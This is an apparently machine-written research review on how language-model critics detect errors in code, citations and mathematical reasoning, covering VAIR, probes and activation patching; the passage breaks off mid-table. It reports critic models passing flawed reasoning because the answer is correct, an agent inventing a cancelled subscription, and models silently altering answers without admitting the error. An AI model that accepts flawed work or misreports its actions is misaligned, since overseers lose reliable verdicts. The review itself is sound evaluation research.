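The planted errors in Mahmud's comparison are easier to find partly because a program made them without any attempt to hide them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code. By contrast, this team paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had access to a critic and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find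 for both researchers and critics.

The natural bugs used for comparison came from ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and human reviewers were less likely to write a complete critique of the code that contained them. One reason is that the natural set included only bugs a person had already caught, while ChatGPT's answers also contained many unnoticed problems. CriticGPT also examined answers, most of them not about code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second rater marked such answers down 6% of the time.

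Selection can also make natural errors harder to detect than usual, as it did when Kong and colleagues kept only the proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts.

The critic's measured advantage over people depended on the choice of bugs. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they often lacked knowledge of the library involved. The models in this study are long out of date, but tests that take their natural errors from a list of known ones still have the same selection problem.

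Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) encountered this problem with citations in *HALLMARK*. They gave language models accurate and false bibliography entries and asked whether each was genuine. This is a narrower task than checking an argument, because an entry records only authors, title, venue and year. The models had no database to consult in the main test. The false entries came from several sources, and the researchers published separate results for each source for three of the models.

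| Source of the entries | Entries | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real citation with altered details | 410 | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| Assembled from templates or real records | 60 | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| False citation found in a published paper | 46 | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Invented by a language model on request | 90 | 65.6% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Accurate citation, wrongly rejected | 513 | 41.1% | 53.3% | 70.2% |

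The planted errors included both the easiest and the hardest to detect, and the natural errors from published papers were about as hard as the altered citations. The critics did worst on the model-written fakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 72.2% of these fakes and 70.2% of the accurate citations, so it could hardly tell them apart. GPT-5.1's d' was 1.2 for altered citations and 0.6 for model-written fakes. GPT-5.1 had written nearly all the fakes itself, but the other two models also did worst on them, so familiarity with its own writing can't be the whole explanation.

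The natural entries again came from audits that had already exposed them. The label problem differs from Mahmud's. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to invent papers and discarded results that closely matched real ones, but a later check showed that 23 of the 113 remaining entries described real papers. They corrected those labels, but any real papers still among the other 90 would make the critics look worse than they are.

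Detection depends on the kind of error as much as on its source. Among the altered citations, GPT-5.1 caught every entry with placeholder names such as John Doe, but only 45% of those that gave a real paper another paper's author list. The 84.6% figure averages both kinds, so it would change with a different mixture.

Kim and colleagues also tested 341 citations that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand, taken from literature reviews ChatGPT wrote in 2023. Here the order was reversed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caught 96% of the invented works, but at most a quarter of the 12 real works cited with the wrong authors. With so few cases the exact rate is unreliable, but it is consistent with the weakness on swapped authors in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the false citations from GPT-3.5 and 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 had invented fewer works, and more of its errors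 were wrong details about real ones.

### Tests built from models' own mistakes

Several tests use natural errors, which experts mark in solutions that models wrote while trying to solve the problems. The best known is Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench. Most of its problems have a single short answer, and about a tenth are open-ended. The models that wrote its solutions were weak or middling even by 2025 standards. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench's main metric, the harmonic mean of the share of errors located and the share of error-free solutions accepted.

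In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes from the long reasoning that models write before they answer. Their dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has 16 sections and about 4,400 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Graduates in the relevant subjects marked each section that contained an error, and critics then had to list all the faulty sections.

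The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score was 40.8. The reasoning models scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 28.4, o1-preview at 27.0 and o1-mini at 19.9, although o1-mini had scored far higher than GPT-4o on ProcessBench. All these scores date from early 2025.

DeltaBench also helps explain why mechanical planting produces easy errors. Most critics were best at finding wrong calculations and worst at finding a wrong strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 score of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Changing a number or an operator therefore creates the kind of error that most critics catch best. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, only 3.1% of the errors were wrong calculations, while 22.7% were errors of reasoning.

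*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems and stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step answers to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Mathematicians, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours checking 1,860 steps in 200 answers and marked 780 steps as wrong. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

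On this set, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3 on the same kind of score, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Both tests consist of natural errors, so the difference between planted and natural errors can't explain the drop. This set has harder problems, far more problems that ask for a proof, mistakes written by stronger models, and stricter labels. The comparison does not show which of these changes mattered most.

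In one of the mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agree at a single point, then treated them as the same polynomial and matched their coefficients. This is invalid because different polynomials can agree at one point. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. The error is hard to catch because the arithmetic is correct and the step looks like a standard argument, which would be valid if the two expressions agreed everywhere.

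Critics that struggled with these answers tended to accept nearly everything, while weak critics of Verilog code rejected far too much. Four models appear in both tests. For whole solutions, Pandit and colleagues report the arithmetic and harmonic means of two rates, the share of sound solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected. The table shows the misses (flawed solutions accepted) and false alarms (sound solutions rejected) calculated from those means.

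| Critic | Olympiad answers: missed | Olympiad answers: false alarms | Verilog modules: missed | Verilog modules: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 2% | 2% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 2% | 26% | 41% |

GPT-4.1 missed four fifths of the flawed Olympiad answers but almost none of the buggy Verilog modules, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The false-alarm rates for the Olympiad answers are rough, because only about 40 of the 200 answers were entirely sound. Most of the errors in both tests are natural. On Mahmud's matched designs, the pooled miss rate was less than 4 points lower for planted bugs than for natural ones. GPT-4.1's miss rate was 78 points higher on Olympiad problems than on Verilog.

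Part of the difference comes from the task. Each module is short and comes with a specification, so a critic can compare the two line by line. An Olympiad proof may depend on a claim that the critic could not have proved itself. The instructions also differ, since Mahmud warned the critics not to assume that code was right because its syntax was valid, which may have made them more suspicious. GPT-5, which was not part of Mahmud's test, handled the Olympiad answers much better, missing 6% of the flawed ones and rejecting 14% of the sound ones.

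McAleese and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with code in 2024. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard competition problems until they had both working and failing programs, then asked people to choose the working one with the help of a critique. The critiques did not help significantly because the critics could not find the bugs. The team suspected that the critics struggled because they had only one attempt to judge each result, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem.

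How hard an error is to catch also depends on the model that wrote it. All three models that answered the Olympiad problems also served as critics, and each was best at catching Claude Sonnet 4's errors and worst at catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with only 4 entirely correct answers out of 72. This fits the finding that GPT-4's false citations were harder to catch than GPT-3.5's. It also limits the conclusions we can draw from Mahmud's matched designs, because all of their natural bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an old and fairly weak family. Bugs from a current model might widen the gap between natural and planted errors.

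### Training on planted errors

Planted errors are also useful as training material. Most of CriticGPT's training data consisted of programs with inserted bugs. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without those programs, the critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. This is probably because a planted bug gives the people who rate critiques something definite to look for. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, which gave the critic less to learn from, but they agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug.

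Compared with ChatGPT, one version of CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned in training not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A team that trains a critic on planted errors and then tests it on similar ones would not notice the difference.

Teaching a model to correct its own work has proved harder. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them, without training the models to write the mistakes. The training did not significantly improve the models, even on simple artificial tasks. They were much worse at correcting their own errors than planted ones, although the planted errors covered the models' own mistakes well. When a model noticed that it had made a mistake, it often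 repeated the same mistake.

Planted errors can match a model's natural errors in kind and still be poor practice for correcting the natural ones. One plausible explanation is that a model makes an error because the wrong step was likely in that context, and whatever made it likely still applies when the model tries again. A planted error comes from outside the model, so the model may consider it unlikely enough to question.

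If that is right, critics should also have trouble with their own model's work, and they did in DeltaBench. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own reasoning than on that of other models, and QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also did worse on their own. The evidence from the Olympiad answers is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers and caught a larger share of the errors in its own.

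## Wrong reasoning that ends in the right answer

In many of these tests a flawed solution also ends in a wrong answer, so a critic can reject it by solving the problem and comparing answers, without following the steps. On the car problem, such a critic will reject the solution that ends in 50 km/h and pass the sound ones, including the one with the 120 km road. It will wrongly pass only the solution that reaches 48 km/h by invalid reasoning. If a test contains few solutions of that kind, this critic will still score very well.

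In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems. The study counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was wrong, so a critic could do well by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions. As problems got harder, critics rejected more of the correct solutions, while the share of incorrect ones they caught showed no clear trend. Solving and comparing would produce this pattern, because a critic that gets a hard problem wrong ends up with a different answer from the correct solution, and usually from the incorrect one too, so it rejects both.

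### A test in which the shortcut fails

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset called VAIR, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Every solution ends in the original correct answer, and every one has one of four planted flaws:

- **Missing premise** (258 solutions). The researchers delete a fact from the question, but the solution still uses it. The car question would no longer give the return speed, and the solution would use 40 km/h anyway.
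- **Shuffled reasoning** (259). The steps appear in random order.
- **Missing reasoning** (228). An essential step is gone, so the solution jumps to its next result.
- **Circular reasoning** (256). Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote confident, academic-sounding text that asserts the answer without deriving it.

Critics graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct. Their instructions were to judge only the validity of the reasoning, and included six graded examples. One was a shuffled solution graded 1, and another used numbers that weren't in the question and got 0. A flawed solution counted as caught if the critic gave it less than 3 for any reason, so the catch rates don't show whether the critic found the planted flaw.

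Two control sets contain solutions whose answers match their reasoning. One has the original sound solutions with correct answers, and the other has flawed solutions with wrong answers, also written by Gemini 3 Flash. The nine models were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also recruited 195 US adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions without seeing any problem twice.

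| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution with a correct answer | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a correct answer (VAIR) | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On VAIR, o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions and gave full marks to the rest. GPT-5 caught 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 caught the most, at 83.4%. The other four models scored between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

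GPT-5's d' falls from at least 3.2 for flawed solutions with wrong answers to at most 1.9 for VAIR. Leniency doesn't explain the drop, because each model's false-alarm rate comes from the same sound solutions in both comparisons.

However, the two flawed sets differ in more than their answers. Gemini 3 Flash could use any plausible error in the wrong-answer solutions, such as a wrong formula or an arithmetic slip, while three of the four VAIR flaws are deletions or rearrangements. Even a critic that read every step carefully might detect a wrong formula more easily than a missing line. Sun and colleagues ruled out another difference, writing style, by having Gemini write 240 wrong solutions in the style of the originals. Five of the models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

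People were 6.3 percentage points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that people judge reasoning more robustly than most of the models do. People were also stricter, rejecting 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%. People's d' on VAIR, which accounts for how often they rejected both flawed and sound solutions, is 1.6. That is about level with GPT-5 and below Claude Fable 5, whose d' is at least 2.3. People also had the easier task, since all their problems came from the school set, while the models were also given competition problems.

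People spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem. But the models wrote more text when they graded VAIR solutions than when they solved the problems, which would make sense if they solved each problem again while grading.

Process reward models had the same problem, even though they are designed to judge individual steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers, and it rejected 20.7% of the sound solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step automatically by having a strong model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. If an earlier step is missing, the strong model fills the gap and still reaches the answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label. Nobody has tested whether this explains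 the misses on VAIR.

### Which flaws escape

The nine models caught most of the circular solutions. Many of them had trouble with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly on missing steps, where people were also close to chance. Sun and colleagues give exact rates for three open models, gpt-oss-20B from OpenAI and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3:

| Planted flaw | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
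|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

Even a strong model can accept a circular argument. One VAIR problem says that Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in all, and asks for the number of trucks. The planted solution appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency", neither of which exists, and declares that the answer must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. It remarked that the named principles were unnecessary, but credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, an equation the student never wrote. This reading is partly defensible, because the solution does state that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is a valid check of the answer. But it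 never shows how to arrive at 20, and a grader told to judge only the reasoning should have taken off at least a point.

DeepSeek-R1 similarly excused a missing step. In the problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The solution computes 60 − 20 = 40 and then gives 25 as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the 15 miles never appeared, inferred that the student must have subtracted them internally, and gave the solution a 3.

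Critics also do this outside mathematics. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested critics that review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Some agents' final replies contained an invented statement, such as a claim to have also canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. One critic that read every step missed 41 of these replies. In 11 of those 41, it named the invented sentence and accepted it.

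### Whether a missing or shuffled step is an error

Missing premises and circular arguments are flaws by any reasonable standard. A circular argument gives no reason to believe its answer. If the question doesn't give the return speed, a solution can only reach 48 km/h by using an invented number.

A shuffled solution is harder to classify because it contains every step of the sound one, and a reader can put them back in order. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to one, calling the order "not ideal" but not a real logical flaw. Some teachers would agree. But GPT-5.4 had been shown a shuffled solution with a grade of 1, so it ignored a grading instruction even if its view of the mathematics was defensible.

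How much a missing step matters depends on the size of the gap. Every written proof leaves something out, and a reader can supply Henry's missing subtraction in a few seconds. Formal logic is stricter. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that derives "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but critics built on language models filled in the rule themselves and passed it, so they were judging a better solution than the one written.

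How strict the critic should be depends on the purpose of the check. If someone only wants to know whether 25 miles is right, the critic can fill in a skipped step without harm. If the critic's verdicts train another model, approving skipped steps teaches that model to skip them, and errors in those steps are easy to miss. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) judges completeness separately from correctness, with a prompt that tells the grader not to check whether the proof is right. VAIR would be easier to interpret if it had done the same, because much of its gap comes from the disputable flaws. A simple average of gpt-oss-20B's rates gives 81% for circular reasoning and missing premises, and 32% for missing and shuffled steps.

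Tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because most critics in MAMath-Bench scored close to zero on swapped steps even though they had been told to look for them.

### What the critics' reasoning shows

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in several ways, first by examining the text that critics write before they give a grade. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify each text by whether the critic solved the problem independently or traced the student's steps, and by whether the critic missed the flaw completely, noticed it but explained it away, or penalized it.

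On a substantial share of VAIR solutions, critics solved the problem themselves and confirmed the answer. They also often missed the flaw or explained it away. When the answer was wrong, they almost never explained the flaw away.

This is suggestive, but the categories are rough. The researchers labeled 100 of the texts by hand and agreed with Claude on about three quarters. Claude's instructions defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so no category fit well when a critic solved the problem first and then checked the steps carefully. For closed models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. Claude judged that GPT-6 Astra had traced the steps in the toy car problem, and that DeepSeek-R1 had done so in the problem about Henry's bicycle trip. Both critics read the steps but judged them too leniently, which is a different failure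 from never reading them.

### What linear probes detect

A critic's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the open models' internal states. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe for valid reasoning has the form

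P(valid) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information. But the model may not use it, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because activations can also hold leftovers from earlier processing.

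Sun and colleagues trained probes on sound solutions that a critic had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. In gpt-oss-20B, the best probe correctly classified about 89% of new examples from these groups. But on VAIR solutions that had fooled the critic, it was right less than half the time, and adding such cases to the training data raised accuracy only to about chance. As the critic reasoned about solutions that fooled it, the probe's estimated probability that the solution's reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

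Sun and colleagues interpret this as the correct answer gradually overriding the model's assessment that the reasoning is invalid. But the critic's verdict was always right on the solutions used to train the first probe, so the probe can't distinguish valid reasoning from reasoning the critic is about to accept. If it learned to predict the verdict, it would fail in just this way when the critic is fooled, and the rising estimate might only show the critic reaching its verdict.

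A probe of gpt-oss-20B's activations, trained on all three types of flaw, identified 84.0% of the solutions with shuffled steps, while the model caught 22.8%. For missing steps the figures were 56.9% and 41.1%, and for missing premises 66.4% and 68.2%. The activations therefore indicate that steps are out of order even when the critic approves the solution, but they carry little extra information about a missing premise. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap on shuffled steps to answer confirmation bias, but a critic that noticed the disorder and didn't consider it an error would produce the same gap.

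### What activation patching proves

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but only an intervention can show that the information affects the verdict. One such intervention is activation patching, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) classes as a causal method. Researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run to the same place in the other, and check whether the output changes.

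Sun and colleagues took VAIR solutions that had fooled a model and made a copy of each, raising the final whole number by one (from 9 to 10, for example) and leaving the reasoning unchanged. They then ran the model on the original solution but replaced its activations at the answer with those from the altered copy. For comparison, they also changed the number in the text. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from "correct" to "incorrect".

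| Model | Number changed in the text | Patched at all layers | Patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

For single-layer patching, the researchers chose the layer where the probe had been most accurate. After patching at all layers, the probe's estimate of valid reasoning fell during the critic's reasoning instead of rising. Patching flipped 40.0% to 66.7% of verdicts for each type of flaw with enough cases to test, and the differences between flaws were not significant.

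The patching result shows that the model's representation of the answer affects its verdict. It does not show that a correct answer stops the model from examining the steps, because the patched answer is wrong, and a critic should reject a wrong answer. In one published example, gpt-oss-20B accepted a vacuous explanation of an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because it believed the student had written 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵. It did not object to the vacuous explanation, yet the example is classified as a strict rejection, the category for critics that spot the flaw and penalize it. The rise in strict rejections after patching therefore overstates how many critics found the planted flaw. A cleaner test would remove the answer and check whether the critic then named the flaw.

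Even with the wrong number plainly in the text, the models still accepted between 13% and 50% of these solutions, so a correct answer was not the reason for those verdicts. The critics may have checked very little. For example, gpt-oss-20B read a solution to a fundraising problem whose answer had been changed from 9 hours to 10, called the explanation unclear, and passed it because "the answer is correct".

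*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a damaged run into a normal one tests whether the replaced part is necessary to maintain a behavior, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Sun and colleagues patched wrong answers into solutions that the critic had accepted, so their experiment tests necessity. They conclude that the correct answer was necessary for many of the failures but not sufficient, since the models caught many flawed solutions with correct answers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions more generally that a successful patch does not show that the patched part is the only route to the behavior.

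### Is training for correct answers to blame?

Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and gets a reward when its final answer is correct. The reward does not depend on whether the steps are valid, or on whether the model can judge anyone else's steps. The explanation is plausible, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it.

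Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, provide a partial test using 13 saved versions of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, from successive points in this kind of training. The model's first-try accuracy on school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during training. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes on each version's activations to detect them. They scored the probes by the area under the curve of hits against false alarms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the main kind of error, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no trend. Another probe distinguished early versions from late ones at the final answer, with a score of 0.93, but was near chance on the reasoning steps.

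Rewards for correct answers changed how this model handled its answers but had no measurable effect on its internal signs of error. That fits the first half of the suspicion, that such training doesn't teach a model to recognize bad reasoning. It doesn't show that the training makes a model trust correct answers too much. The task was arithmetic, not judging solutions, and even the earliest version of the model had already had 200 training steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found a related effect. On some tasks, a model improved its accuracy through shortcuts, and its written reasoning shrank to a high-level plan that nobody could check step by step.

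Some evidence doesn't fit this account. Reasoning models' scores on VAIR have risen from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, and Sun and colleagues think some developers may already have found a remedy. Models also aren't always better at producing correct reasoning than at judging it. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own Olympiad answers, all three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A critic that accepted everything would score the same on both measures, so these models did detect some of their errors. To settle the matter, someone would have to test the same model on VAIR before and after training it on correct answers.

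### Errors inserted into a model's own reasoning

Other research suggests that reasoning models can recover from errors that they never mention. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the start of a chain of reasoning containing an arithmetic mistake, then made reasoning models continue from it as though it were their own. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted text adds 3 and 4 to get 6. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continued from there, found 10 eggs left over and concluded that Janet makes $20. Then, without mentioning the change, it wrote a final answer in which she uses 7 eggs, sells 9 and makes $18.

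Three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer without openly correcting a mistake in their reasoning on 55% to 78% of school problems and 41% to 59% of harder ones. They corrected the mistake openly on less than 6% of the school problems. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake openly on 42.7% of the school problems and silently on 20.1%. Phan and colleagues call the silent recovery a "hidden critique ability".

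The researchers tested two simpler explanations for silent recovery. One was that models remember the answers to well-known problems, but on newly written problems silent recovery was just as common for the two larger DeepSeek models and more common for the other two. The other was that models ignore their reasoning and start again from the question, but the DeepSeek models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases when the question was hidden. That makes a completely fresh start unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model detected a mistake. The corrupted reasoning still contains 16, 3 and 4, so a model that adds 3 and 4 again while writing its answer will get 7 whether or not it noticed the incorrect 6.

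Silent recovery was far rarer when the mistakes were the models' own than when they were inserted. Phan and colleagues report it in less than 2% of ordinary solutions, but most ordinary solutions contain nothing to recover from. Among those whose reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, their figures imply a recovery rate of about 5% to 11% on the school problems. This agrees with the earlier finding that models trained on planted errors remain poor at correcting their own.

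To find out what happens inside the model, the researchers compared two runs on each of 1,000 problems. One had sound reasoning, the other had an inserted error from which the model recovered, and both ended in the correct answer. They averaged the activations over the final answer in each run and then averaged the difference over all the problems. The result is a single direction in the space of activations, which they call the critique vector, v. Steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer while the model works:

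h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should strengthen the tendency and a negative α should weaken it. The researchers translated the vector into the words it makes more likely, which were "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and "however", some of them in Chinese.

Steering also affected how well the models judged solutions written by others. On ProcessBench, α = 1 raised the share of errors that the models located by about 5 points. The combined score, which also covers performance on sound solutions, rose by just over 2 points for each of the four models, and α = −1 lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. Qwen3-4B rejected more sound solutions when steered, so part of its gain may come from being stricter. On ordinary problem-solving tests, the gains were small and uneven. On one competition set, the DeepSeek-derived 32-billion-parameter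 model solved one more problem out of 30, which raised its score from 63.3% to 66.7%.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, are less optimistic about such signals. They trained a probe on a small Qwen model to predict whether its solution would end in a wrong answer, and it scored 0.95 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yet steering against the error signal never improved accuracy by more than 4 points, and strong steering lowered accuracy by 6 points in the smaller of two models. Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. A diagnostic signal could be enough for a critic, which only has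 to report errors, but this one predicts wrong answers, so it would not help with VAIR.

### Repairing an error and reporting one

Recovering from an error in one's own reasoning is a different task from judging someone else's solution. In the experiments with inserted errors, a model succeeds if its final answer is correct and isn't asked whether anything went wrong, whereas a critic has to report the error. If DeepSeek-R1 read a solution with a missing subtraction and silently supplied it, that would be useful in a solver, but the same behavior leads a critic to approve Henry's solution.

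The position of an error also matters, because models treat text as their own or the user's according to where it appears in a conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The main test used 14 open models with no special training in reasoning, and on average they were 64.5% less likely to reach the correct answer when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of this difference, so the models could often have corrected it but had not tried. Position had a much smaller effect on mistakes that models had really made. When Tsui showed these to the same models in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

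In Tsui's experiments, models corrected errors more easily in a user's message than in their own output. The critics read the VAIR solutions in a user's message, so reluctance to correct their own words can't explain why they accepted those solutions.

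## Confident wording, claimed authority and polished form

A correct answer can lead a critic to accept bad reasoning, and good prose might do the same. A critic that rejects the plain claim that the car averages 50 km/h might accept it in a solution that sounds certain, cites a theorem or looks like a textbook page. This effect is hard to measure because rewording a step often changes what it claims, and because a critic that accepts more flawed steps when they sound confident may also accept more correct ones.

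### One step in four versions

A clean experiment would write each step in four versions, crossing sound and flawed content with plain and confident wording. For the last step of the car problem, the versions might be:

| | Plain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The car covers 2d km in d/24 hours, so its average speed is 48 km/h. | The car clearly covers 2d km in d/24 hours, so its average speed is undoubtedly 48 km/h. |
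| Flawed | The car drives at 60 km/h and then at 40 km/h, so its average speed is 50 km/h. | The car clearly drives at 60 km/h and then at 40 km/h, so its average speed is undoubtedly 50 km/h. |

Suppose that, over many problems, a critic rejects 80% of the flawed steps in plain wording but only 66% in confident wording. The reason depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of sound steps it rejects. If that rate falls from 15% in plain wording to 7% in confident wording, the critic's d', which measures how well it tells flawed steps from sound ones, stays at about 1.9. Confident wording has then only made the critic more lenient, which a stricter instruction could correct. If the false-alarm rate stays at 15%, d' falls to about 1.4. The critic has then become worse at telling flawed steps from sound ones, and changing its strictness will not fix that.

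The new wording must also leave the content unchanged. Adding "undoubtedly" gives a critic nothing new to check, but "by the standard averaging theorem" adds a claim that a critic would be right to give some weight if the theorem existed. A test of claimed authority therefore measures both how far a critic defers to sources and how well it recognizes invented ones.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used a similar design with human readers. They had a model explain its moral verdicts on 400 scenes, each consisting of a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others had an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone at random with words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound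 explanations, 39.4% of those with an omission and over 65% of those with a contradiction or an invented detail.

Confident wording lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed readers' trust in the system. This estimate pools sound and flawed explanations, so it doesn't show whether confident wording made readers worse at telling the two apart.

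### Explanations make judges more lenient

The closest test on models compares answers with and without an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions about medical images, charts and photographs, and asked them to judge answers written by GPT-5.4 mini, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct. The models judged each answer on its own, with a plain justification, with step-by-step reasoning, and with arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques. They always saw the image.

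| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
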